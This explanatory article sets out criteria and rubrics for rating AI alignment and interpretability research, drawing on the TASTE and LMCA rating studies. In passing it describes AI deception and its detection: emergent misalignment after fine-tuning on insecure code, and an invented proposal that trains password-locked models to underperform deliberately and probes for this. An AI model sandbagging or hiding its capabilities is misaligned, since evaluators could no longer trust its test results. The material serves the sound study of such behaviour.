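# Criteria for rating the quality of alignment and interpretability research

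## Why safety research is rated by experts, and what a rubric does

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Definitions vary, and a common one covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behavior. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that scientists do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. Most current work therefore aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

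Interpretability researchers want to know why a system behaves as it does. Developers choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns, and the trained network is a very large set of numbers that nobody can simply read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mechanistic branch of the field. This branch mainly looks for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognizable concept, and circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a computation. Researchers who think they have found a feature or circuit can test this by altering the relevant parts of the network and checking whether its behavior changes.

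Grant-makers have to judge the quality of safety research before it starts, and peer reviewers have to judge it afterwards. More recently, researchers have also run rating studies, in which experts score a batch of work to compare its sources, such as people with and without AI help.

### What the reviewer has in hand

A proposal sets out a question, a method and usually who would do the work and how long it would take. The work hasn't been done yet, so the reviewer has no result to check and has to predict whether the method will work and whether anyone would learn anything if it did.

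A conceptual writeup is an argument. It may describe how an AI system could come to cause harm (a threat model), define a vague term such as agency, or propose a training method that nobody can test yet. It may also be a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions behind such work as ones that have no realistically accessible right answer and no accepted method for settling them, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments.

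An empirical finding comes with experiments and, ideally, the code and data. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives several examples in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), including the discovery by Betley and colleagues that language models became notably misaligned after further training on insecure code. Most interpretability results are also empirical findings. A reviewer of a finding can rerun the code, try the method on a second model or notice a missing control, and so has more to check than the reader of a proposal.

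Judgment is still necessary, though. In activation patching, a common test for circuits, a researcher runs the network on a corrupted prompt, swaps in one component's activity from a clean prompt, and measures how much of the original behavior comes back. The code runs properly whichever measure the researcher chooses, but Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice can reverse the ranking of which components matter.

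### Why judgment stands in for measurement

Research doesn't need a panel of experts to rate it when a metric captures its goal. For example, Anthropic, the AI developer, has published work that uses metrics to score ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's stated belief. Carlsmith calls such domains "number go up" and distinguishes them from normal science, where experts ask whether someone ran an experiment well and whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data. Those questions are fuzzier, but he thinks scientists have a good record of answering them, because new experiments and formal proofs keep correcting the answers. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science.

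He calls the rest conceptual research. Evaluators of this work form a view by thinking and arguing, and can never look up the answer. People disagree widely on such questions, and the disagreement tends to last.

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how it can be checked when someone has to judge it, not by its subject. Even a proposal for a thoroughly empirical experiment therefore counts as conceptual when a reviewer reads it. The experiment may settle the question a year later, but the reviewer has to judge the proposal before then.

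For some questions, nobody can safely run the decisive test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. The most direct way to learn whether a powerful system is aligned is to release it and see what it does. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone must then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. This is the reason for treating experts' preferences as the right answers, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) do in *TASTE* when they test AI models on safety proposals.

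Those preferences may not fully deserve that role. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues against trusting them. The paper criticizes the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents, but much of its reasoning applies to any panel of reviewers. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can correctly recognize a picture of a bus even if they struggle to say what makes it one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard to supervise. If reviewers' errors all lean the same way, a second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake instead of catching it.

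Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were thought to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would presumably have rated work on the aether highly. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment cannot count on recovering this way, because an overconfident verdict could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

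They conclude that on hard-to-supervise tasks, human approval does not show that the work is correct, and they expect the problem to be worse for research by AI. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the test is about. Copies of one model share blind spots. AI systems can also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for humans to follow. Ten sound studies that each give evidence of safety provide much weaker evidence together than ten independent ones if they all rest on the same assumption, and a reviewer who scores papers one at a time will not see that.

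These arguments don't include an estimate of how often experts pass false alignment results, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many errors in current AI work are relatively easy to catch. Lan and colleagues describe one real case from interpretability, in which two studies proposed contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both looked credible and passed peer review. A third study later found that each was partly right and that the two couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

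Carlsmith could fairly call this normal science working as it should. But Bowkis and colleagues stress that experiments that look clear-cut still involve many small judgment calls, such as which behaviors to look for, how to build the test, and how to read a transcript. For a rating study, the timing matters more than this disagreement, because the correction came after publication and reviewers score papers before such corrections appear.

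### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Reviewers seldom rely on the work alone. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, or can look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at who reviewed it. Most people do some of both. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be capable of inventing it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same details would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a manager's code check may catch accidental bugs but miss ones an employee has hidden on purpose, so its reliability depends on the manager's grounds for trusting the employee.

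Fluent, well-referenced research prose is fair evidence of care when a human expert wrote it, but weaker evidence when a language model did, because a model can write fluently about almost anything.

### The parts of a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria reviewers score, the scale they use, and what each score means. A criterion is one quality that reviewers score separately, such as novelty or feasibility. An anchor is a description or example that defines a point on the scale. On a five-point feasibility scale, for example, a 4 might mean that the named team would probably finish the plan on time, but that one step could fail. The overall score is the reviewer's direct judgment of the whole work, rather than calculated from the other scores.

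In blinded review, the reviewers do not learn who or what produced the work. In Carlsmith's terms, blinding removes the evidence about process and leaves only the output. This guards against deference to famous names and prejudice for or against AI, but it discards some useful information. Blinding can also fail. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each text from their raters and report that it was often obvious when a language model had written it.

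Their rubric shows what separate criteria are for. Raters read a short argument and a critique of it, then score the critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including centrality (how central the point under attack is), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness and clarity. There is also an overall score. One argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought".

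The objection fails because the first premise is only a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a person can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. The problem is in the second premise. Three experts gave the objection full marks for centrality and clarity, between 0 and 0.20 for correctness, and at most 0.05 overall. If they had rated only centrality and clarity, this worthless objection would have received full marks.

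The choice of criterion also affects comparisons between whole batches of work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals by AI models with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Two studies with the same proposals and reviewers could therefore report quite different gaps if one rated presentation and the other rated expected success.

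### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent the scores are, both between reviewers and when the same reviewer rates the same work again a month later. Validity is how well the scores track what the study is meant to measure.

The Aunt Dahlia critique shows how reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cooper and colleagues also gave it to Claude Opus 4, an AI model from Anthropic, which mistakenly accepted the objection and scored it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. If three reviewers all reasoned that way, each would score its strength at 0.9, and they would agree perfectly about an objection that is wrong. Adding thirty more reviewers who reasoned the same way would not correct the error.

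A little algebra explains why. Write the score that reviewer j gives to work i as

score(i, j) = q(i) + b(i) + e(i, j)

where q is the true quality of the work, b is the error about it that all reviewers share, and e is the error peculiar to one reviewer. If the individual errors are independent, averaging over k reviewers divides the variance of e by k. It leaves b exactly as it was. Measures of agreement are no help, because they compare e with the differences between works, and those differences include b. Shared error therefore looks just like quality.

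People who label data for AI systems face the same problem. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), annotation teams consistently treat agreement between annotators as the main sign of quality and rarely check whether an annotator would give the same label again later. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, where annotators can agree closely on which students are engaged and still miss quiet engagement.

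Low reliability is itself a problem, because scores that mostly reflect who did the reviewing cannot track quality closely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, three experts rated the same responses. Only about 27% of the variance in their scores reflected differences between the responses (q and b together, in the notation above). On correctness, the reliability coefficient (maximum 1) was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.43 for the average of three. Averaging helped, but much of the disagreement was principled. The experts worked from different clinical frameworks, and when one scored high the others systematically scored low. Averaging such scores combines competing ideas of good work and may not measure any of them well.

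### What a rating study has to decide

The designers of a rating study face these choices roughly in this order, because the early ones limit the later ones.

1. What will the reviewers read? A single form for proposals, conceptual writeups and empirical findings ends up asking about the feasibility of work that is already finished.
2. What should a high score forecast? A funder wants to know which projects will pay off, while a journal may care more about which findings will hold up when others repeat them. Until the designers answer this, nobody can say whether the scores are valid.
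3. Which criteria will reviewers score, and will they give an overall score as well?
4. What scale will they use, and what anchors it? A trial on a few sample works will show whether reviewers read the anchors the same way.
5. Who reviews, how many people score each work, and what may they know about its origin? If the study is blinded, the designers also need a plan for prose that gives its author away.
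6. May reviewers discuss their scores and revise them? Cooper and colleagues let raters who differed widely talk it over and add a new rating, but always kept the original, so that agreement before the discussion remains measurable.
7. Which score, or which weighting of several, decides the comparison? The designers should fix this before they see any data. With half a dozen criteria and a free hand over the weights, it is often possible to find a combination that favors the side one was hoping for.

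## Criteria for research proposals

Reviewers can only score a proposal by comparing it with earlier work or by forecasting how the research will turn out. Five criteria cover most of what they can judge at this stage: novelty, feasibility, importance, expected effectiveness and soundness of method.

Reviewers need certain facts to judge a proposal on each criterion, so study designers should choose the proposal format along with the criteria. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave human and AI writers the same template, which drew on grant guidelines and had fields for the title, problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, example test cases and fallback plan. A study of safety proposals should add fields for the closest earlier work and the team's resources.

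### Novelty

Novelty is how far the work differs from what others have already published. Much safety research appears on blogs and forums, so raters need a definition of "published" that makes clear whether these count. When Baig and colleagues asked AI models which of two TASTE proposals was more novel, they told the models to compare against literature that included the Alignment Forum (a discussion site) and AI developers' safety blogs.

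A good question for human reviewers is "What is the closest published work, and what does this proposal add to it?" Having to name that work helps them avoid the most common mistake, which is rating how new the idea is to them. Some definitions of novelty encourage this mistake. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), experts rated "perceived originality" using a definition that also included sophistication, which is a different quality. In TASTE, 9% of the disagreements that reviewers discussed arose mainly because one reviewer didn't know about relevant earlier work.

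A literature search helps show whether a proposal is new, but it doesn't settle the question. In *rTaste* (2026), two AI models searched preprints and classified 415 proposed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 387 of them as distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 298 as distinct and most of the rest as close variants. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva et al., 2025) compares an idea with earlier papers one aspect at a time instead of using a single cutoff, since an idea may use new data and an old method. A proposal should therefore name the most similar existing work and say which part is new.

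### Feasibility

Feasibility is how likely the proposed team is to complete the work within its time and budget. A reviewer can't judge this without knowing the team and the budget, because an AI company can easily train fifty copies of a model and most students can't. The reviewer also needs the list of steps, the rough computing cost, any special access to models or data, and some account of the hardest step.

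When rating feasibility, reviewers can easily confuse whether the team will finish the project with whether it will like the result. A project that ends in a clear negative result was still feasible.

Studies also use the word "feasibility" for other things. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked which of two plans had fewer unnecessary steps, which is closer to economy. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), reviewers gave one score for feasibility, timeline and risk awareness, so a simple plan that would certainly work could lose marks for not discussing its risks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, criticize a benchmark that estimated feasibility from citations to papers related to each step. A widely cited method may still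 be wrong for the step or not fit with the other steps.

### Importance

Importance is how much the result would matter for making AI systems safer if the work succeeded. The reviewer should assume success, so that doubts about the method don't lower this score as well. The reviewer can ask who would act differently, and how, if the team delivered exactly what it promises.

A proposal has to state what it will deliver and who would use it. Reviewers who misread this criterion usually score the topic instead. Detecting deception in AI systems is an important topic, but a fifth benchmark for it may not change anyone's decisions. Under the British research funder EPSRC's guidelines, reproduced in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers similarly check whether an applicant identifies the benefits and who would receive them. They also check whether the work is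 timely.

### Expected effectiveness

Expected effectiveness is how likely the method is to achieve its aim if the team carries out the plan exactly as written. To judge this, the reviewer needs a pilot result or a similar case where the method worked, the existing method that the new one has to beat, and a statement of what would count as success.

Rating a proposal by its chance of success works well for a proposed detector or training technique. It works less well for an open question, such as whether models behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. A reviewer who expects the answer to be "no" may give the project a low rating, even though that answer would be worth knowing. For such proposals, it is better to rate how likely the study is to give a clear answer either way.

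Of the five criteria, this one probably involves the most guesswork. In TASTE, the largest cause of disagreement, at 23%, was differing expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Carrying out the work can also prove a forecast wrong, as *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) found by having researchers execute both human and AI proposals.

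### Soundness of method

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a research proposal as sound if the planned experiments can test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusions. A proposal can be sound even if its hypothesis is false. The reviewer should ask what the main claim is, which experiment could show it to be false, and what else could produce the same result. The proposal has to describe its data, measures, baselines and controls.

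Moussa and colleagues use the same word for whether similar methods have worked before, which is closer to expected effectiveness. Their dataset includes an example of how faults differ in severity. A brain-imaging proposal on attention had no neutral condition to serve as a baseline, which counted as a major weakness. It also left unclear how the researchers would choose which small regions of the scan to analyze, which counted as a minor one.

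SoundnessBench tests how well AI models can judge the soundness of research proposals before any results exist. Ho and colleagues began with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness, and left out those with middling scores. An AI model then reduced each paper to a proposal without results. The final set has 1,099 proposals, 641 from papers the reviewers rated sound and 458 from papers they rated unsound.

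Twelve AI models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals but also recognized only 36% of the sound ones. The exact rates are dated because newer models have replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Rubric designers can learn from the type of mistake GPT-5.4 made when judging proposals. One proposal promised speech software that would be cheaper to run, but none of its listed measures covered cost. GPT-5.4 identified the gap but still judged the plan sound, citing its standard datasets and sensible baselines. The model could detect more glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals the datasets and measures of an unrelated field, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A hurried human reviewer could also approve a plan because it looks like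 a good experiment, without checking that it tests the claim.

Twelve machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The published recall figures imply that they agreed with the original reviewers on 260 proposals (80%). They rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that the original reviewers had found sound, but accepted only 17 of the 208 found unsound.

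One likely reason is that the full papers contained details or persuasive results that the plans lacked. Some of the researchers may also have been strict, and we can't distinguish the two explanations with only one judgment per proposal. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary proposals, since the benchmark leaves out middling cases. Under either explanation, a rubric should let reviewers record missing details separately from flawed methods.

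### The TASTE rubric

Baig and colleagues built their rubric around choosing ideas for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which runs four-month research projects. Ten safety researchers imagined themselves as mentors choosing ideas for the next group of fellows. They read three proposals at a time, all answering the same question, ranked them, and gave each one three scores from 1 to 5.

The high-level score covered the problem, the research question and the deliverable, and the approach score covered the plan for carrying out the work. Reviewers were told to concentrate on the overall score, which covered the whole proposal. By default, they were to treat it as an average of the other two, weighted toward whichever mattered more in that area of research.

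The reviewers also knew the available resources: two fellows, four months, $15,000 of computing a month for each fellow ($120,000 in total), unlimited use of Anthropic's Claude models, and no access to the company's internal tools or data. The AI model that wrote the proposals had instructions to plan for $10,000 a month. The mismatch probably did little harm, since a plan made for a small budget also fits a larger one. Planning for a larger budget than the reviewers had in mind could have made good proposals look unaffordable.

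Several instructions were about what to overlook:

- Scope: a plan could be slightly too long or not fully worked out, because the program would adjust it later. Needing a drastic change of direction was a real fault.
- Minor faults: reviewers were not to mark a proposal down for choosing the wrong model or dataset, which the fellows could fix along the way.
- Duplication: repeating a well-known public paper and adding nothing new cost marks. Repeating unpublished work that the reviewer happened to know about did not. Reviewers judged larger or more realistic versions of existing work on their merits.
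- Fit to the prompt: reviewers were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because Baig and colleagues considered all of the answers good enough.

Because these instructions are lenient about scope, a reviewer who follows them judges whether the core of the project is doable, not whether the plan as written fits into four months. That suits a program that reworks its projects, but not a funder that pays for the plan it receives. A funder with a specific call would also want to score how well each proposal fits the call. Goel and colleagues measured fit by asking experts which of two plans better met the requirements of the research goal.

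One AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, generated all 135 proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals written for the fellows program by researchers at Anthropic, the safety research group Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. For each of these, the model generated a question that might have prompted it. The team wrote more questions and discarded any that were too vague or gave away the original idea.

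For each question, the model wrote 80 short proposals in batches of four, and an AI grader kept the best of each batch. Another AI step scored the remaining 20 by how closely they resembled the human proposals, as a rough sign of quality. An AI agent, with human feedback, then picked three varied proposals for each of 45 questions. Finally, the model expanded each proposal and compressed it again to 200–250 words, ten times, and an AI judge chose the best version.

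Baig and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for resemblance made the proposals better but less novel. They also told the model to avoid nearly all mechanistic interpretability, which another team handled. TASTE therefore offers little evidence on how the rubric would work for a proposal about features or circuits.

### Scoring sections or scoring qualities

The two secondary scores in TASTE follow the sections of the document. The high-level score combines importance with novelty, and the approach score combines feasibility, soundness and expected effectiveness. EPSRC similarly separates "vision" from "approach". Si and colleagues had reviewers score novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness separately, along with an overall score, and write a reason for each.

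TASTE's form is quick to fill in and records a judgment that mentors have to make anyway. But the score can hide a reviewer's reasons. One reviewer may give a proposal a 3 because it is important but impractical, and another because it is neat but pointless. Baig and colleagues had to record the reviewers' discussions to learn that 21% of disagreements came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

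They also had five AI models compare the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals on those three criteria. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42 for tractability). The models' ratings of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). This is hard to interpret because the models may be poor at judging importance. Separate scores from the researchers themselves would have been much clearer.

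Rating proposals on separate criteria can reveal weaknesses that an overall preference does not show. Goel and colleagues had experts compare research plans that an AI model wrote before and after extra training, for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the later plans 70% of the time overall, but only 36% of the time on feasibility and 44% on clarity. Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping novelty and feasibility separate.

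Scoring each quality separately takes longer, though, and the scores may be correlated in practice. According to the TASTE instructions, even its two separate scores, for the research question and the approach, usually rise and fall together. TASTE's form is probably enough for picking next year's projects, but a study that compares two groups of proposals should score the qualities separately and keep the overall score too.

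### A worked example

The following proposal is invented, and so are its scores.

> An AI model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills looks safer than it is. Its wrong answers look just like honest mistakes. We want to find out whether we can tell the two apart from the network's internal activity, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity and flags deliberate wrong answers. We will train ten copies of a small open-weight model to answer chemistry questions wrongly unless the prompt contains a password, then collect deliberate mistakes (without the password) and honest ones (with it). We will train the probe on six copies and test it on the other four, counting 90% accuracy as success. The project needs two researchers for four months and $15,000 of computing per researcher per month.

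| Criterion | Score (1–5) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3 | Suppose a search finds earlier probes for lying and earlier models with passwords, but no study that combines them. The combination is new and the parts are not. |
| Feasibility | 5 | Two people could train ten small models within weeks, for much less than the budget. |
| Importance | 4 | A developer could use a working probe to decide whether to trust a failed test. Models that learn to fail by themselves may differ from these, which keeps it from a 5. |
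| Expected effectiveness | 2 | The probe will probably reach 90%, but perhaps only by detecting the password. It would then be useless on a model that has none. |
| Soundness of method | 2 | Every deliberate mistake comes without the password and every honest one comes with it, so the experiment can't tell a probe for deliberate failure from a password detector. |

The proposal includes a comparison, a numerical target and models held back for testing, so a reviewer who checks only for these might give soundness a 4. The fault is easy to repair. The team could train half of the copies the other way around, so that the password triggers the wrong answers, and use both kinds to train and test the probe. The password would then no longer reveal the answer. This repair might raise two of the five scores, soundness to 4 and expected effectiveness to 3.

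On the TASTE form, the high-level score might be 4. A reviewer who treats the password problem as a detail that the fellows would fix in the first week, like a poor choice of dataset, might give the approach a 4 and the proposal a 4 overall. A reviewer who treats it as a flaw in the experiment might give a 2 for approach and a 3 overall. TASTE's instructions don't make clear how to score a fatal flaw with a one-line fix, so a designer who borrows the form should tell reviewers whether to score the plan as written or as repaired.

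## Criteria for conceptual arguments and safety writeups

Cooper and colleagues have a rule for the case that TASTE leaves open. A critique that points out an obvious loophole in a proposed alignment technique should score highly, even if a small patch would close the loophole. But an objection to a general thesis loses some of its strength if the author could avoid it with a minor and obvious change.

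Reviewers of conceptual work need many such rules, because they have only the argument to go on.

### Arguments and conclusions

Cooper and colleagues think people can rate arguments about utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good they do overall, even though nobody has shown that it is the best moral theory. If Alice proposes the theory, Bob could object that in cases like the trolley problem, most people's verdict on an act seems to depend on more than its consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. Alice and Bob can probably agree that the trolley objection is more central but rests on intuition, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute. If Alice has already limited her theory to finite cases, they can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters.

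The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), rests on the thesis that arguments about philosophical questions are easier to rate than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues add that context makes rating arguments easier still, and that scoring one quality at a time sometimes helps. They first support the thesis informally, observing that philosophers have settled few of their big debates but opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and that textbooks mainly teach arguments.

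The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques of 442 position texts on topics such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Rating a short pair of position text and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes.

### The seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | Question for the rater | What a 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? | The position would collapse. |
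| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | It refutes them completely. |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? | It contains no false claims. |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? | The meaning is clear and reasonably precise. |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument? | All of it is padding. |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? | It makes one point only. |
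| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality. |

A dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity, since a patient reader can work out exactly what it means. Dead weight includes complaints that an author ignores the complexities of an issue, unless the critic names one of those complexities, but it doesn't include bad arguments or long-winded explanations. The single-issue score describes the critique without measuring its quality.

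The strength of an objection depends only on the reasons given. "Most philosophers reject this view" gets no credit, and a general complaint that the author doesn't justify their claims usually gets none either. An objection that says only that one particular claim is unjustified gets a low score, unless that claim is obviously suspect. An objection also gets no credit if anyone who holds the position would already have taken it into account. For example, supporters of a policy proposal already know that policies can have downsides.

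Raters calculate the overall score by multiplying strength by centrality, then adjusting for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing and insight might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation in confused, error-filled text might get only 0.5.

### Why strength times centrality

Imagine a reader who fully believes a position. Centrality c means that if the claims under attack were false, the reader's credence in the position (the probability they assign to it) would fall from 1 to 1 − c. Strength s means that the critique lowers their credence in those claims from 1 to 1 − s. Afterwards, the claims hold with probability 1 − s, in which case the position stands, and fail with probability s:

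credence in the position = (1 − s) × 1 + s × (1 − c) = 1 − sc

The critique therefore refutes the position by the proportion s × c, assuming it affects the position only through the claims it attacks.

The same arithmetic works when the reader starts out less certain. Suppose an author argues that a safety plan will probably fail because it has two possible faults. The faults are independent, each is 50% likely to be real, and either would make the plan fail, so the chance of failure is 75%. Ruling out one fault would cut this to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique aimed at that fault has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of the fault, its strength is 0.5 and the chance of failure falls to 62.5%. This is a drop of one sixth, which equals the centrality times the strength (1/3 × 0.5).

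Raters often disagree about the two factors but agree about their product. One position in LMCA is that people should use approval voting, in which they can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critic gives the example of Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she has a strategic reason to vote only for A.

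One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave 0.35 overall. Their centrality and strength scores may differ because critics rarely say exactly which claim they are attacking. Alice's case counts somewhat against approval voting as a whole and strongly against the narrower claim about strategy.

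Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they compare raters only on the product of the two scores. They kept both questions on the form because answering them helped raters think and made their scores easier for others to understand. Still, splitting the judgment into separate qualities made the individual scores less comparable.

The product also explains how raters treat mistakes. A critic who refutes a position and then adds a false claim has still refuted it, so the false claim lowers the correctness rating but not the strength rating. A critique that is nine-tenths wrong but contains one good argument should generally get the same product as that argument alone, unless the rest of the text changes what the argument means.

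Strength can fall if the critic adds a failed attack on another part of the position, but centrality rises to offset this. For example, refuting a claim with a centrality of 0.5 gives a strength of 1 and a product of 0.5. If the critic also attacks the rest of the position and fails, centrality rises to 1, strength falls to 0.5, and the product is still 0.5.

A study that scored only the product would therefore reward critics for listing every objection they could think of. Scoring only correctness would reward nitpicking, because a critique can be entirely correct without weakening the position.

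### Aunt Dahlia again

The argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs shows the scores at work. The weak critique from earlier finds a hidden "ought" in the first premise, about what she believes. A better critique finds it in the second premise, that all of her beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to mean that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim. The same three experts rated both critiques:

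| Score | Critique of the first premise | Critique of the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Apart from the overall score, only strength and correctness clearly separate the two critiques. The expert who gave 0.20 for correctness may have been crediting the critic for recognizing that the argument is logically valid. None of the experts had to decide whether anyone can ever derive an "ought" from an "is", because someone who thinks it is possible could still agree that this attempt fails and agree about why.

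### How closely the raters agreed

Most examples in LMCA are less clear-cut. To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues took a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They first rated the critiques without seeing each other's scores, then discussed the scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were supposed to change a score only for a specific reason, not just because others disagreed.

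Distance was a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores, with 0 meaning identical ratings. The raters' average distances from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The later figures overstate independent agreement because each rater's own scores are part of the group average and the raters had spent hours persuading each other.

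Much of the improvement may not have required discussion. Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset, started at a distance of 0.123 and reached 0.077 by rechecking her ratings before she saw anyone else's. She could also consult AI judges' ratings, but felt that these helped little compared with looking again. She is only one rater, but rechecking takes much less effort than a six-person meeting, so a rating study could try it first.

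Large disagreements arose most often because raters read the texts differently or had different views of how much detail a critic must give to refute a position. Some raters also disagreed about whether an argument was right. Large gaps on correctness often arose because a rater had estimated by eye how much of the critique was true and got it wrong, and these gaps were easy to fix. In the end, all but three of the large disagreements shrank to gaps of at most 0.3 between any two raters.

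One of the three was about intuition. According to a position text, lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so the critic finds it odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The published overall scores range from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on whether the rater shares the critic's intuition.

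Another case concerned a plan to make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether the plan's author had already taken this obvious objection into account, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. In the remaining case, the raters read the text differently and found each other's readings implausible.

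These results show that a small group of raters can agree fairly well about arguments. Cooper and colleagues did not measure how closely the same raters agreed about the conclusions, so we can't tell from this study whether arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. They could have made the comparison by asking every rater for their credence in each conclusion.

Their claim about context has better support, since so many disagreements came from missing background. For instance, one author argues that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic replies that an act can only wrong people who would have existed anyway. Many people find that principle attractive, but philosophers know of serious problems with it. The critique is strong only if raters ignore those problems, and the texts don't make clear how much a reader should know.

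### AI judges

The best AI judge in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, was 0.169 away from the final group average, further than any human rater had been before the discussion. It did better at choosing between two critiques of the same position. On a measure that gives more weight to clearer differences in quality, its error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference.

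A judge's apparent quality depends heavily on the measure. When Cooper and colleagues used squared error on the overall score, only a few leading models beat a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average score, just over 0.3. Squared error penalizes large mistakes heavily, so an unsure judge does best by giving middling scores. An AI judge may also pick up on style. Long critiques by the dataset's creators were almost always strong and AI-written ones were disproportionately weak, so recognizing the kind of author would help a judge even if it understood little of the argument.

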